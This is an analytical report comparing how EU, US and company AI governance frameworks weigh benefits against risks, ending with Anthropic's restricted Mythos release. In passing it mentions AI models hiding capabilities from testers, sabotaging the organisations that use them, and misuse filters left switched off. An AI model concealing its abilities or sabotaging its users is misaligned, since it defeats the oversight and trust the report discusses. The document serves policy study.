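Article 9 does not define an acceptable risk. Providers will look for guidance in a harmonised standard, an officially recognised standard that carries a presumption of compliance, as in device law. Europe's standards bodies have drafted one for risk management, prEN 18228. ETUC, the European trade union confederation, reports in its *AI Standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) that the drafters finished a version in December 2025 and sent it to the Commission before the public could comment.

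CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), in the version for public comment dated May 2026, requires the provider to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but does not fix the level. ISO 14971, the medical-device standard, does the same. Its structure also follows ISO 14971, including a policy from top management, a risk-management file, and separate evaluations of individual and overall residual risk.

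The benefit-risk analysis for residual risks that fail the criteria is missing from that structure. In the AI draft, the next heading after residual risk evaluation is the completeness of risk control, and no heading in the contents mentions benefit. The draft has one annex on acceptability criteria for interference with fundamental rights and another on the evidence for such criteria, so a provider might still consider benefits when writing those criteria.

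The draft can still change. *AI Risk Management* (2026), a listing by the German standards body DIN, gives 11 September to 11 November 2026 as the period for public comment in Germany. Even if the final standard included a benefit-risk analysis, a provider could comply with Article 9 in another way, because harmonised standards are voluntary.

### Intimate images and other banned uses

From 2 December 2026, the AI Act also bans AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. The Digital Omnibus added both to the Act's list of prohibited practices, which already included most social scoring and emotion recognition at work. The seller of a "nudify" app cannot keep it on the market by showing that few of its images spread or that its customers value them.

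Like the ban on radioactive toys, this ban doesn't allow individual approvals. But a radioactive toy may carry only a tiny risk, whereas an app that digitally undresses real people in photographs harms someone whenever it works as intended. Its R is high, so it would also fail a strict risk-only rule. The ban shows that legislators can refuse to count some users' enjoyment as a benefit, but not that they would reject a low-risk product for being useless.

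Rules of this sort also depend on legislators being able to name the use, which is easy for an app with one function. A general image generator may produce the same pictures if a user gets round its safeguards, but banning every model that could do so would also stop people from using them for advertising layouts and book covers. Legislators can demand better safeguards for such a model, but they cannot determine whether the whole model is worth having by judging one use.

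### The Code of Practice for general-purpose models

The Act treats general-purpose models separately from high-risk systems. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act calls models with systemic risk, must assess and reduce systemic risks. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The main guide to meeting these duties is the Code of Practice of July 2025, which the European Commission describes as a voluntary tool written by independent experts. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined.

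The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out how a company decides whether to release a model. The company first identifies the model's systemic risks, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and develops scenarios for each. It then tests the model and estimates the probability and severity of harm, in numbers or in words such as "moderate" and "critical".

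Measure 4.1 covers the acceptance criteria. For each risk, the company must define measurable tiers, mainly by what the model can do, with at least one tier above the model's present level. It must explain how it will use the tiers to decide whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable, and why that method works. It must also leave a safety margin in case its tests missed a capability or users get round its safeguards.

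For example, a company might define two tiers of biological capability. At the lower tier, a model can explain published laboratory methods, and at the higher tier, it can guide a novice through making a dangerous virus. If tests put a model just below the higher tier, the company cannot call the risk acceptable on that result alone, because the testers may have missed some of what the model can do and better tools may later make it more capable.

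Measure 4.2 allows the company to proceed only if it has found the systemic risks acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards, restrict the release or hold the model back, and then repeat the assessment. The measure makes no exception for a model of great value. A company that followed the Code could not release a model with an unacceptable biological risk even if the model would also speed up the search for vaccines.

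The Code leaves companies a little room to consider benefits when setting T, but doesn't let them use benefits to excuse a model that exceeds it. Measure 4.1 lets companies add "other suitable metrics" to their tiers and does not expressly exclude benefit. Markus Anderljung, one of the vice-chairs who led the drafting, had co-written the paper by Koessler and colleagues that calls benefits the key consideration in choosing how much risk to accept. But the Code also requires signatories to interpret every measure in light of the aim of assessing and reducing systemic risk. A company that raised a tier because its models were useful would still have to explain why the risk was acceptable at the higher level.

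Benefits have a clearer place in the choice of safeguards. The Code's preamble encourages methods that reduce a risk while keeping useful capabilities, such as protecting against biological misuse without unduly weakening a model's use in medicine. Under this approach, a filter that blocks only dangerous questions about viruses is better than one that blocks all of them. Like the Parliament's amendment to Article 9, this compares two ways of making a product safer and assumes that the product is worth making.

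The Code also relaxes some duties depending on how a model compares with others. It does not require a company to protect a model against theft if the model is less capable than one that anybody can download. It also allows less outside testing and reporting for a model that is similarly safe to, or safer than, a suitable reference model. This is marginal-risk reasoning, and it has the same weakness as American device clearance, since nobody may have asked whether the reference model did more good than harm.

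The company sends its reasons to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, in a Model Report. Measure 7.2 requires a detailed justification for why the risks are acceptable, the conditions under which that justification would fail, and an account of how the company reached its decision, including any part that outsiders played. Measure 7.1 requires the report to describe the model's capabilities and expected uses. A company could mention benefits there, but stating that people will use the model to write software does not show how much better off they will be.

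After release, the Code also has companies gather information about a model's effects only to learn whether a risk has become unacceptable. If a model caused no more harm than expected but proved nearly useless, the Code would not require its developer to reconsider the release, although a European device maker would have to do so in the same situation.

### American agencies and the benefit of their own AI

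The US government's rules for its own use of AI do mention benefit. In March 2024 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies for the president, issued memorandum M-24-10. It covered AI that affects people's rights or safety, such as software that helps decide who receives government assistance. Before using such AI, an agency had to complete an impact assessment covering the AI's purpose, expected benefit, risks and data.

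The memo required agencies to support the claimed benefit with measures of good results for their mission, such as lower costs, shorter waits or less danger to life, that they could check once the system was in use. If quantifying the benefit was not feasible, they had to explain what good they expected and why AI suited the task better than the alternatives. Agencies were not to use the AI if its benefits did not meaningfully outweigh its risks.

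M-24-10 also told agencies to stop using a system if they could not reduce its risks to an acceptable level. Together, the two instructions come close to the two-condition rule. The request to compare AI with alternatives added something like a need test, which neither FDA nor the ICRP applies.

The Trump administration replaced the memo in April 2025 with M-25-21. The new memo combines the two earlier categories into "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. Before using such AI, agencies still have to complete an impact assessment that states the AI's purpose and expected benefit, with metrics or a qualitative analysis. They also have to record the costs, the likely effects on privacy and civil rights, an independent reviewer's findings, and an official's acceptance of the risk.

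M-25-21 does not repeat the instruction to reject AI whose benefits fail to outweigh its risks. Agencies must document the benefit, and an official who signs the assessment may well compare it with the costs and risks in the same file. But the memo does not require a refusal when the risks exceed the benefit. Agencies may also exempt small pilots, and their chief AI officers may waive a requirement that would increase risk overall or unacceptably impede critical work.

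US agencies publish inventories of their AI uses. The 2024 edition listed more than 1,700, each with a statement of its purpose and expected benefit. The Social Security Administration, for instance, uses a model to find disability claims that staff will probably approve, so that those claims can be decided sooner. The agency can measure the time saved, but a full benefit case would also have to check whether other claimants wait longer as a result.

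The Department of Veterans Affairs has better evidence than most for one of its systems, REACH VET, which uses health records to find the patients at highest risk of suicide so that clinicians can contact them. McCarthy and colleagues (2021), writing in *JAMA Network Open*, found that the programme was associated with more outpatient care, more safety plans and fewer recorded suicide attempts, but found no difference in deaths by suicide. People can still disagree about how much good the programme does, but they have results from real patients to consider.

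An agency can state a benefit more easily than a model's developer could. The agency assesses one use, knows who is affected and can compare results from before and after it adopted the model. If one agency uses a language model to summarise medical notes, another uses the same model to sort complaints and a third uses it to translate letters, each can judge the benefit of its own use. The developer would have to add up the benefits of those uses and many others, most of which it has never seen.

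### The NIST framework

Much of this approach also appears in the AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, published in January 2023 for voluntary use. Under its recommended steps, an organisation examines and documents the potential benefits of what an AI system is meant to do (Map 3.1) and the potential costs, including non-financial ones (Map 3.2). The organisation also decides whether the system achieves its intended purposes and whether to go ahead (Manage 1.1).

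Effectiveness is therefore a factor in the final decision, unlike under Article 9. NIST's accompanying playbook goes further and describes formally weighing a system's risks against its benefits as standard practice, since AI may not be the right solution to a given problem. But the framework is voluntary and sets no level of acceptable risk. An organisation can follow Map 3.1 by writing a paragraph about the productivity gains it hopes for, and no regulator will assess it.

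NIST's framework includes benefits partly because it belongs to a different tradition from the European rules. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes general risk standards from safety standards. General standards such as ISO 31000 treat risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's goals, so they cover opportunities as well as harm, while safety standards such as ISO/IEC Guide 51 cover only harm. Ziosi and colleagues favour safety standards for frontier AI because their priority is protecting people. A company's assessment of its own opportunities also differs from a regulator's benefit-risk analysis, because the company can count profit as an opportunity even if the public gains nothing.

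Ziosi and colleagues add that developers of frontier models have to look beyond intended uses, because what a model can do depends on how people prompt it and which tools they connect to it. They make this point about misuse, but it also applies to benefits. Map 3.1 concerns the benefits of intended functions, but the most valuable use of a general-purpose model may be one its developer never intended.

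### Federal testing and the state laws on frontier models

None of these American rules governs the public release of a frontier model. In May 2026 the White House was considering an executive order that would come closer. According to press reports recounted in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026), officials and industry executives would work out how the government could examine new models before release. One option was to put the National Security Agency and two other security offices in charge.

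The plan concerned security, and Hatheway describes no judgement of benefit in it. The government might also have been able to review a model without being able to block it. Hatheway objects that a review without consequences is not real oversight, and that companies should not help to design their own examination. A benefit test added to such a review would also lack consequences, because officials who concluded that a model was not worth its risk could not stop its sale.

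Existing federal tests are similar. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, examines models under voluntary agreements, mostly for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. In May 2026 it announced expanded agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, besides those it already had with Anthropic and OpenAI.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies on disclosure. It requires large developers of frontier models to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. In the framework, developers must explain their thresholds and safeguards, and how they review them when deciding whether to deploy a model. With each new model, they must also publish a report that includes the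 intended uses and a summary of their risk assessments.

SB 53 mentions benefits in its opening findings, where legislators acknowledge what AI could do for Californians, and in its plan for a public computing cluster, but it does not make them a condition of release. It also leaves the risk limit to developers, who must publish their own T and follow their own frameworks. The state can fine them up to $1 million per violation if they don't.

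New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, similarly requires developers to publish frameworks and report serious incidents. The stricter version that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden developers to deploy a frontier model that created an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage.

That clause of the bill did not mention weighing benefits, but American courts often decide whether a risk is unreasonable by asking how burdensome precautions would have been and how useful the activity was. A developer sued under it could have argued that its model's medical uses made a small risk reasonable, and the state could have replied that the same risk was unreasonable for a model that did little good. Legislators removed the prohibition in amendments agreed on with Governor Kathy Hochul, so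 New York's courts will not have to decide whether it included a benefit test.

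## AI developers: Anthropic's risk-benefit determination and the risk-only frameworks

California's SB 53 leaves AI developers to decide whether benefits matter in their safety frameworks. Since February 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has promised to explain whether the good its models do justifies the risks that remain. Meta, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also mention benefits in their frameworks, but they base their release decisions on risk.

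### From a limit to a comparison

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), describes the original design. Anthropic defined levels of capability and, for each level, the safeguards that would keep catastrophic risk acceptable. It would pause if it could not put those safeguards in place in time. This was a risk-only rule, with no exception for a model of enormous value.

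On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the previous version of its policy with version 3.0. Anthropic states in the introduction to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that one purpose of the policy is to ensure that the benefits of its models exceed their costs for the world at large. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, keeps that aim.

Anthropic's reason for the change was competition. The total risk from AI depends on every developer, so a careful company that stops may let careless ones set the pace and lose its chance to do safety research. Anthropic therefore no longer promises to reduce its own risk to an acceptable level regardless of what its rivals do. It recommends strict standards for the whole industry and commits itself to separate, less demanding plans.

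This argument applies to product Y, which has a large risk and a larger benefit. It gives a developer a reason to exceed T when stopping would make the world less safe. It gives no reason to refuse product X, although a rule that compares benefits with risks would exclude X.

In his personal account of the change, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic employee Holden Karnofsky (2026) expected some people to be upset that the company was moving away from hard commitments. He pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. Both can be right, since people may rely on a pledge even when the company has reserved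 the right to withdraw it.

Some of the old limit remains in an appendix to version 3.4. It applies to "highly capable" models, meaning roughly those that could replace Anthropic's whole research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. If every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will do the same or wait. But if a careless rival is close behind, no limit applies. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing even then, but the decision would have to rest mostly on weighing the risks against the benefits.

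### The steps in section 3.3

Anthropic compares risks and benefits in a Risk Report, a public document that covers its deployed models and its riskier internal ones. Under section 3.3 of its policy, the company first describes the catastrophic threats it considers, each model's test results, and the safeguards it uses.

It then assesses at least four threats separately: known types of chemical and biological weapons, new types of such weapons, AI systems that sabotage the organisations relying on them, and AI that automates research in sensitive fields. For each, Anthropic estimates the risk left after its safeguards and judges whether its models have crossed a capability threshold. For known weapons, the threshold is the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree.

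Anthropic next assesses overall risk, and then makes a "risk-benefit determination", in which it explains whether it believes the benefits justify the risks and, if so, why. Medical-device makers follow much the same order under ISO 14971. As with the overall judgement on a device, the company has to address benefits however low the risks are, so on paper the requirement applies to product X too.

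Section 3.3 requires Anthropic to give an explanation but does not require it to withdraw a model that fails the risk-benefit determination. The April 2025 US rules for federal agencies have the same gap.

Anthropic must provide a further analysis if it both finds that AI systems like its own impose a high absolute risk across the industry and relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead. The analysis must cover how Anthropic's models and safeguards compare with competitors', how that comparison affected its risk assessment, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. It must also include any benefits of keeping Anthropic's models available or advancing the frontier, including the company's ability to contribute to safety research and policy.

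The extra benefits analysis matters because marginal risk is easy to misuse. Suppose a model does 50 units of good and carries a risk of 30. Without it, its users would switch to rival models that do 45 units of good at a risk of 28. It is fair to compare either the totals, 50 against 30, or the marginal figures, 5 against 2, and both ways the good is about twice the risk. A company that compares its total benefit of 50 with its marginal risk of 2 makes the good look 25 times the risk. Section 3.3 does not expressly forbid this, but it requires the company to disclose how it used comparisons with competitors in its argument.

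Experts at Anthropic draft the Risk Report, and their colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, approve the report and decide on any plans that depend on it. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to hold the company to its public mission. The board and the Trust must approve the report only if marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to go ahead. A report that relies heavily on benefits, but not on marginal risk, needs approval only from the two executives.

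### The February 2026 report

Anthropic published its first Risk Report in February 2026, when its most capable model was Claude Opus 4.6. The company rated the risk from each of its priority threats as low, then discussed benefits for about four pages under three headings.

| Benefit claimed | Examples given | Figures given |
|---|---|---|
| Steering AI towards especially useful work | Discounts for nonprofits, extra support for users with social aims, tools for genomics and scientific literature | Discounts of 70–75%; more than 10,000 scientists used the tools in 28 days |
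| Making safety practices cheap enough for others to copy | Training and testing methods, defences against misuse and theft of models, the scaling policy itself | None |
| Informing the world about AI | Advice to policymakers, data on AI and jobs, published tests of dangerous capabilities | None |

Neither figure measures a benefit. The discount shows what Anthropic gives up, not what a charity achieves with the software. The count of scientists is better evidence because it shows that people use the tools, but wide use doesn't establish a benefit, since the antibiotic Panalba was widely used too. Anthropic could have shown a benefit by comparing how long scientists took to do an analysis with and without the tools, or how many of the resulting hypotheses held up in experiments. For genomics, it wrote only that it believed its tools allowed Claude to make significant contributions.

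The most important claim is under the second heading, because a safety method that every developer adopts could reduce risk far beyond one company's products. Anthropic noted that several of its methods were widely used and that it was the first company to adopt a scaling policy. These facts are relevant, but Anthropic did not estimate how much safer any other developer's models had become, or how soon someone else would have found the same methods.

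The list leaves out Claude's most obvious benefit, the work that paying customers get done with it. Anthropic counted only what it contributes beyond the industry as a whole, and most customers would buy a similar model elsewhere if Claude disappeared. This standard is stricter than one chosen to make the company look good, and it avoids comparing total benefits with marginal risk. But almost everything left on the list depends on Anthropic being a leading developer, so any model that brings in money and keeps the company at the frontier contributes to the benefit, whatever customers do with it.

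Staying at the frontier also has a drawback, which Anthropic discussed just before the benefits. It can speed up other developers, who can copy Claude by training on its answers, learn from leaks, or raise money more easily because Anthropic has shown that the business pays. Anthropic wrote that faster progress might be dangerous because it gives researchers less time to study models that are informative but not yet very risky, and governments less time to regulate. It also wrote that speed might help, for example by preserving democracies' lead over authoritarian states. It said it wasn't obvious whether acceleration did more good or harm overall.

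That admission weakens the conclusion considerably, because the same activity produces both the benefits and the acceleration. Suppose the listed benefits are worth 20, the direct risks cause a loss of 5, and acceleration could bring anything from a loss of 30 to a gain of 30. The net result could then be anywhere from a loss of 15 to a gain of 45. More detail about discounts and research tools would barely narrow that range. Only a view on acceleration would narrow it substantially, and Anthropic said it could not yet offer one.

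In a two-sentence determination, Anthropic concluded that its development and deployment to date "pass a societal cost-benefit test", because they keep the company in a position to carry out potentially beneficial activities. It called acceleration a caveat that was difficult to analyse.

Anthropic said it kept its discussion of benefits brief because current risks were low, and that the discussion might have to carry more weight if risks rose. This is a sensible way to divide effort, and close to what Fischhoff proposed for very small risks. It also means that Anthropic treated the benefit question mainly as preparation for product Y. The policy's text resembles a rule that always requires considering benefits, but in February the company applied it more like the exception rule.

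A short benefit case relies on the claim that risk is low. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, checked one part of that claim in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. Anthropic had argued that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. METR, which also saw non-public material, did not think the report adequately supported this conclusion. METR's finding concerns the argument, so the risk itself may still have been very low.

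A second part of the claim rested on a mistake. Anthropic relies on classifiers, automatic filters that block help with biological weapons. It later disclosed that from May 2025 to April 2026 these filters did not run on conversations between its models and the contractors who rate their answers. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the cybersecurity blog ai.rud.is, puts the gap at about 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges. Anthropic reviewed the conversations it had kept and found no evidence of worrying misuse. But when it weighed benefits against risks in February, it wrongly believed that the filters covered these conversations. If the benefits exceeded the risks by a wide margin, the conclusion could still hold despite this error, but nobody can tell how wide the margin was because Anthropic had measured neither the benefits nor the risks.

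### The August 2026 report

Anthropic published its second Risk Report on 14 August, covering the period to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. It raised its rating for the risk of misaligned AI in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that the company thought its arguments would probably still support "very low", but chose the higher rating because of uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. Anthropic kept its rating for the risk from automated research at "low", but was less confident in it because its best tests had become too easy for its models. It also rated the risks from both known and new types of chemical and biological weapons as low, with substantial uncertainty about the new types.

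By Anthropic's own reasoning in February, the benefits now had somewhat more work to do. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a long commentary on the document, lists what the company claimed:

- restricting access to its model Mythos Preview while using it to help secure important software;
- refusing to allow certain uses of its models in surveillance and autonomous weapons;
- supporting state laws on AI safety, including SB 53, and opposing a federal law that would override them;
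- showing that a company can succeed commercially while acting responsibly;
- safeguards, a data-retention policy, and research on the character, alignment and welfare of its models;
- publishing information about its models and accepting scrutiny from independent parties;
- work on the effects of AI on jobs, and support for especially beneficial uses.

This list is longer than February's, and some of its claims are more credible than a statement of good intentions, because a company gives up income when it holds back a model or turns down military uses. But the list still consists of things Anthropic does, with no estimate of what anyone gained from them.

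Safeguards are an odd item on the list of benefits, because the risk term, R, already includes their effect on Anthropic's own models. If filters cut a model's risk from 10 to 4, the company cannot also count the 6-unit reduction as a benefit. Safeguards count as a benefit only if other developers copy them and reduce their own risk, which is how Anthropic described it in February.

Anthropic's comparison also includes only catastrophic risks but allows benefits of any size. As ai.rud.is points out, cyberattacks are not one of the four threats and have no risk rating of their own, although cyber incidents drove many of the changes in the August report. Yet the company counts its efforts to secure software as a benefit. It treats jobs the same way. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that the threats exclude mass job losses, and a comment beneath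 it quotes the passage in which Anthropic lists its research on job losses among its benefits. That research therefore adds to B, even though job losses caused by Claude add nothing to R.

Anthropic could reply that a pandemic or a loss of control over AI would be so much worse than unemployment that ordinary harms barely change the total. That is plausible when the chance of catastrophe is substantial. But when the company rates that chance as low, ordinary harms may make up a large share of the damage its models do, and leaving them out favours approval.

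Anthropic reached the same conclusion as in February. Benzinga reports that the company said its models still passed a societal cost-benefit test but acknowledged that this could change as they became more capable.

Mowshowitz doubted that the discussion of benefits belonged in a risk report. He gave the claims some credit, but thought they fell far short of what people had hoped for from Anthropic and that the company could not be objective about its own value. He also argued that much depends on how one expects Anthropic to behave in future, since the purpose of being at the frontier is to have influence there later. If he is right, a large part of B is a promise about future conduct, which records of past use cannot confirm. An approver would have to decide how far to trust the company's leaders under pressures they have not yet faced.

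### One company, many models

In both reports, Anthropic claimed benefits from its work as a whole rather than from a particular model. The February conclusion covers its "continued AI development and deployment to date", and the August section on benefits covers what Anthropic achieves by operating as a frontier AI company.

Version 3.4 appears to require more. At the end of Section 3.3, Anthropic commits to carrying out "the assessments above" for each model the report covers, although it may group similar models if it justifies the grouping. This commitment directly follows the list for marginal risk, so it could be read as covering only that list. The broader reading is more natural, because Anthropic would otherwise have no stated duty to assess even the ordinary risks of each model.

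Grouping models works much better for risk than for benefit. In February Anthropic concentrated on Opus 4.6 and reasoned that its other models, being less capable, were no more dangerous. If the strongest model has a risk of at most 5, it is reasonable to assume the same of the weaker ones. But a weaker model may do much less good, so the strongest model's benefit doesn't set a minimum for the rest. Suppose a company sells three models with benefits of 40, 19 and 1 and risks of 5, 5 and 2. Their total benefit is 60 and their total risk is 12, so the company passes easily, even though it would do better without the third model, product X, whose risk exceeds its benefit.

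The company-wide approach is defensible because Anthropic's influence over legislation and its credibility with other developers cannot sensibly be divided among Opus, Mythos and its other models. But the company could still ask what it would lose by withholding one model while continuing to sell the others.

Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic has an internal model, known only as Model 2, which it does not intend to release. The model is only somewhat more capable than Anthropic's strongest released one, so the company may lose little by withholding it. Even so, the decision shows that Anthropic can keep its position without selling everything it builds, so the benefits of that position cannot automatically justify every release. A separate benefit case for Model 2 would also be quite different from one for a public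 model, because all of its benefits have to come through work inside Anthropic.

### The timing of the reports

Under its policy, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months rather than with each new model. When the company releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, it must publish an analysis of that model's risks but need not publish anything about its benefits.

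Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, for example, after 15 July, the cut-off date for the August report, so that report did not have to cover it. The next report is due by mid-February 2027, so customers may have used Opus 5 for more than six months before Anthropic has to explain whether the model's benefits justify its risks.

The determination is therefore a periodic review of what the company is doing, whereas a drug regulator or a British minister deciding on a reactor must be satisfied before the product or practice begins. A review can still be useful, as it is for medical devices already on sale, because evidence of benefit is far better once people have used a product. It also suits a company that releases models every few weeks and would struggle to write a full benefit case for each. But a review after release cannot keep a useless model off the market, and withdrawing one could be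 as slow as it has been with phenylephrine.

When Anthropic publishes the risks of a significantly more capable model, it could shorten the delay by adding a page on what the model does that its existing models do not, and for whom.

### What outside reviewers examine

Anthropic must commission an outside review when a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out information that an independent safety researcher would consider important. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request one. Under section 3.6 of Anthropic's policy, the reviewers address whether the report contains enough information to assess the risks, how strong its reasoning is, whether they disagree with any of its key claims, and how the company could reduce the risks further.

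Benefits are not on that list. A determined reviewer could still assess them, because the statement that benefits justify the risks is surely a key claim and the reasoning behind it is part of the report's reasoning. But nothing requires this, and the selection criteria make it less likely. Anthropic looks for people with significant experience of testing AI for dangerous capabilities and tendencies. Such people may know how a model could hide its abilities during a test, but an economist or someone who designs clinical trials is more likely to know how to measure whether a tool speeds up genetics research.

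METR's review of the February report was narrower still, covering only the section on automated research. The policy does provide some protection against bias, since it bars reviewers from having a financial stake in Anthropic and requires that they be free to publish criticism. Anthropic could extend this protection to the benefit claim by adding it to the list as a fifth topic and appointing a reviewer with different skills.

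### Meta, OpenAI and Google DeepMind

In its 2025 framework, Meta said that it took benefits into account when deciding how to develop and release advanced models. But the decision depended on whether a model would enable someone to carry out a catastrophic attack, such as releasing a biological weapon. Meta would stop developing a model that uniquely enabled such an attack, and would not release one that gave significant help towards it.

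The word "uniquely" makes Meta's highest threshold a test of marginal risk. A new model would not reach it if an attacker could do the same with an existing tool. Meta, which often made its models free to download, had a particular interest in that comparison because each release also changed what the next model would be compared with. Two developers could take turns releasing slightly more dangerous models, and each could truthfully say that it had added little risk.

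The second version of Meta's framework, from 2026, lists the anticipated benefits of its models near the beginning. Meta judges deployment by residual risk, but also allows for unspecified "additional factors". These might include benefits, in which case Meta could refuse a safe model that does little good, or release a valuable one whose risk would otherwise be too high. They could equally be legal or commercial considerations. An outsider cannot tell which of the four approval rules Meta follows, and Meta has not promised to explain afterwards how benefits affected a decision.

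The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework presents caution about dangerous capabilities as a way to enable beneficial uses of AI safely, but benefits are not part of its test for release. A model with "High" capability in biology, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement must have safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm before OpenAI deploys it, and a model with "Critical" capability must also have them during development. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

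OpenAI also reserved the right to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks in the world had changed, announce the adjustment, and determine that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Anthropic's equivalent provision requires an account of the benefits of going ahead, but OpenAI's does not, so a model that adds little risk could qualify even if it also does little good.

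Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework works in a similar way. The company defines capability levels at which a model could cause severe harm without further safeguards. Under the September 2025 version, when a model reaches one of these levels, DeepMind prepares a safety case and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable before launching the model publicly. Benefits influence how strict the safeguards should be. When it announced the first version in May 2024, DeepMind warned that strong safeguards could slow innovation and keep many people from using helpful capabilities, and said it wanted to balance these drawbacks against the reduction in risk. Benefits have the same limited role in the European Code of Practice.

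## Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra: release limited to selected users

A developer can give different people different access to the same model. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each had a model that was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting security flaws in software, which made it valuable to defenders but dangerous if criminals used it. Both companies kept the strongest of these abilities from the public and offered them to selected organisations. They considered benefit as well as risk when choosing those organisations.

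### Why Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. According to its launch statement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious software flaws that the makers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It found them almost entirely without human guidance. Anthropic feared that such a model could make cyberattacks more frequent and destructive, and did not yet have safeguards good enough for a general release.

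The same ability could help software maintainers fix flaws before criminals found them. Anthropic expected other developers to have similar models soon, so it wanted to give defenders a head start. It gave the model to eleven named partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It called the programme Project Glasswing, promised up to $100 million in free use of the model, and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

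Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy did not require the limited release of Claude Mythos Preview. In a footnote to the model's *System Card* (2026), Anthropic states that the decision "does not stem from" the policy. The policy does not include cyberattacks in its list of threats, and Anthropic concluded that catastrophic risk from the listed threats remained low. It thought the risk from new kinds of biological weapon would stay low even if everyone could use the model.

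In the LessWrong discussion of *Anthropic is really pushing the frontier*, people disagreed about what the footnote meant. One view was that the policy had failed to control the release. A commenter replied that Anthropic might have found a specific danger that the policy was not written for. The commenter's reading fits the system card better. But Anthropic had published no limit for cyber risk, so outsiders could not tell how much risk would have been acceptable, or whether Anthropic would have made the same choice under more commercial pressure.

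Another post, *Anthropic did not publish a "risk discussion" of Mythos when required*, objects to when Anthropic published its analysis of the model's risks. Many partners had already been using the model for several weeks by then.

### The White House objection and the June expansion

In late April, Anthropic planned to admit about 70 more companies, which would have brought the total to roughly 120. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* cites an unnamed official who said the White House had told the company it opposed the plan. The White House was concerned about security, and The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access* reports a second concern, that officials thought Anthropic had less computing capacity than its competitors. Anthropic replied in a statement to Axios (*Washington has a new Anthropic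 problem*, 2026) that "compute is not a constraint" and that it was discussing new members with the government.

The security concern is about risk, because each new member is another place where someone could steal or misuse access. The capacity concern is about benefit, because when computing power is short, each new member leaves less for existing ones. A wider release can then do less good if the new members maintain less important software. The government published no reasoning, so outsiders can't tell how much weight it gave either concern.

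On 2 June, Anthropic announced a larger expansion than the one the White House had reportedly opposed. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) describes adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to the roughly 50 initial partners. Many were in industries mostly missing from the first group, such as power, water and healthcare. Anthropic chose organisations for which a successful attack could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each organisation had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access.

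Anthropic released its next model in two forms. Fable 5 was open to anyone but blocked high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5 lacked the relevant blocks, and Anthropic offered it only to a small number of trusted partners. The government soon intervened again, with a White House directive of 12 June that banned foreign nationals from using either form, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic switched both off for all users, and Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reports frustration across the cybersecurity industry. Nationality is a crude way to sort users by either risk or benefit, since the ban treated a foreign engineer who repairs hospital software in Ohio the same as a stranger abroad.

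By October, Anthropic was offering a later version, Mythos 5.1, to security professionals through a programme with three levels of access, and was moving Glasswing's members into that programme.

### How much good the restricted release did

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress update published on 22 May, reports that Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, with most partners finding hundreds each. Finding a flaw protects people only once someone repairs it, and repairs had become slower than discovery. Some volunteers who maintain open-source software asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not keep up with the reports.

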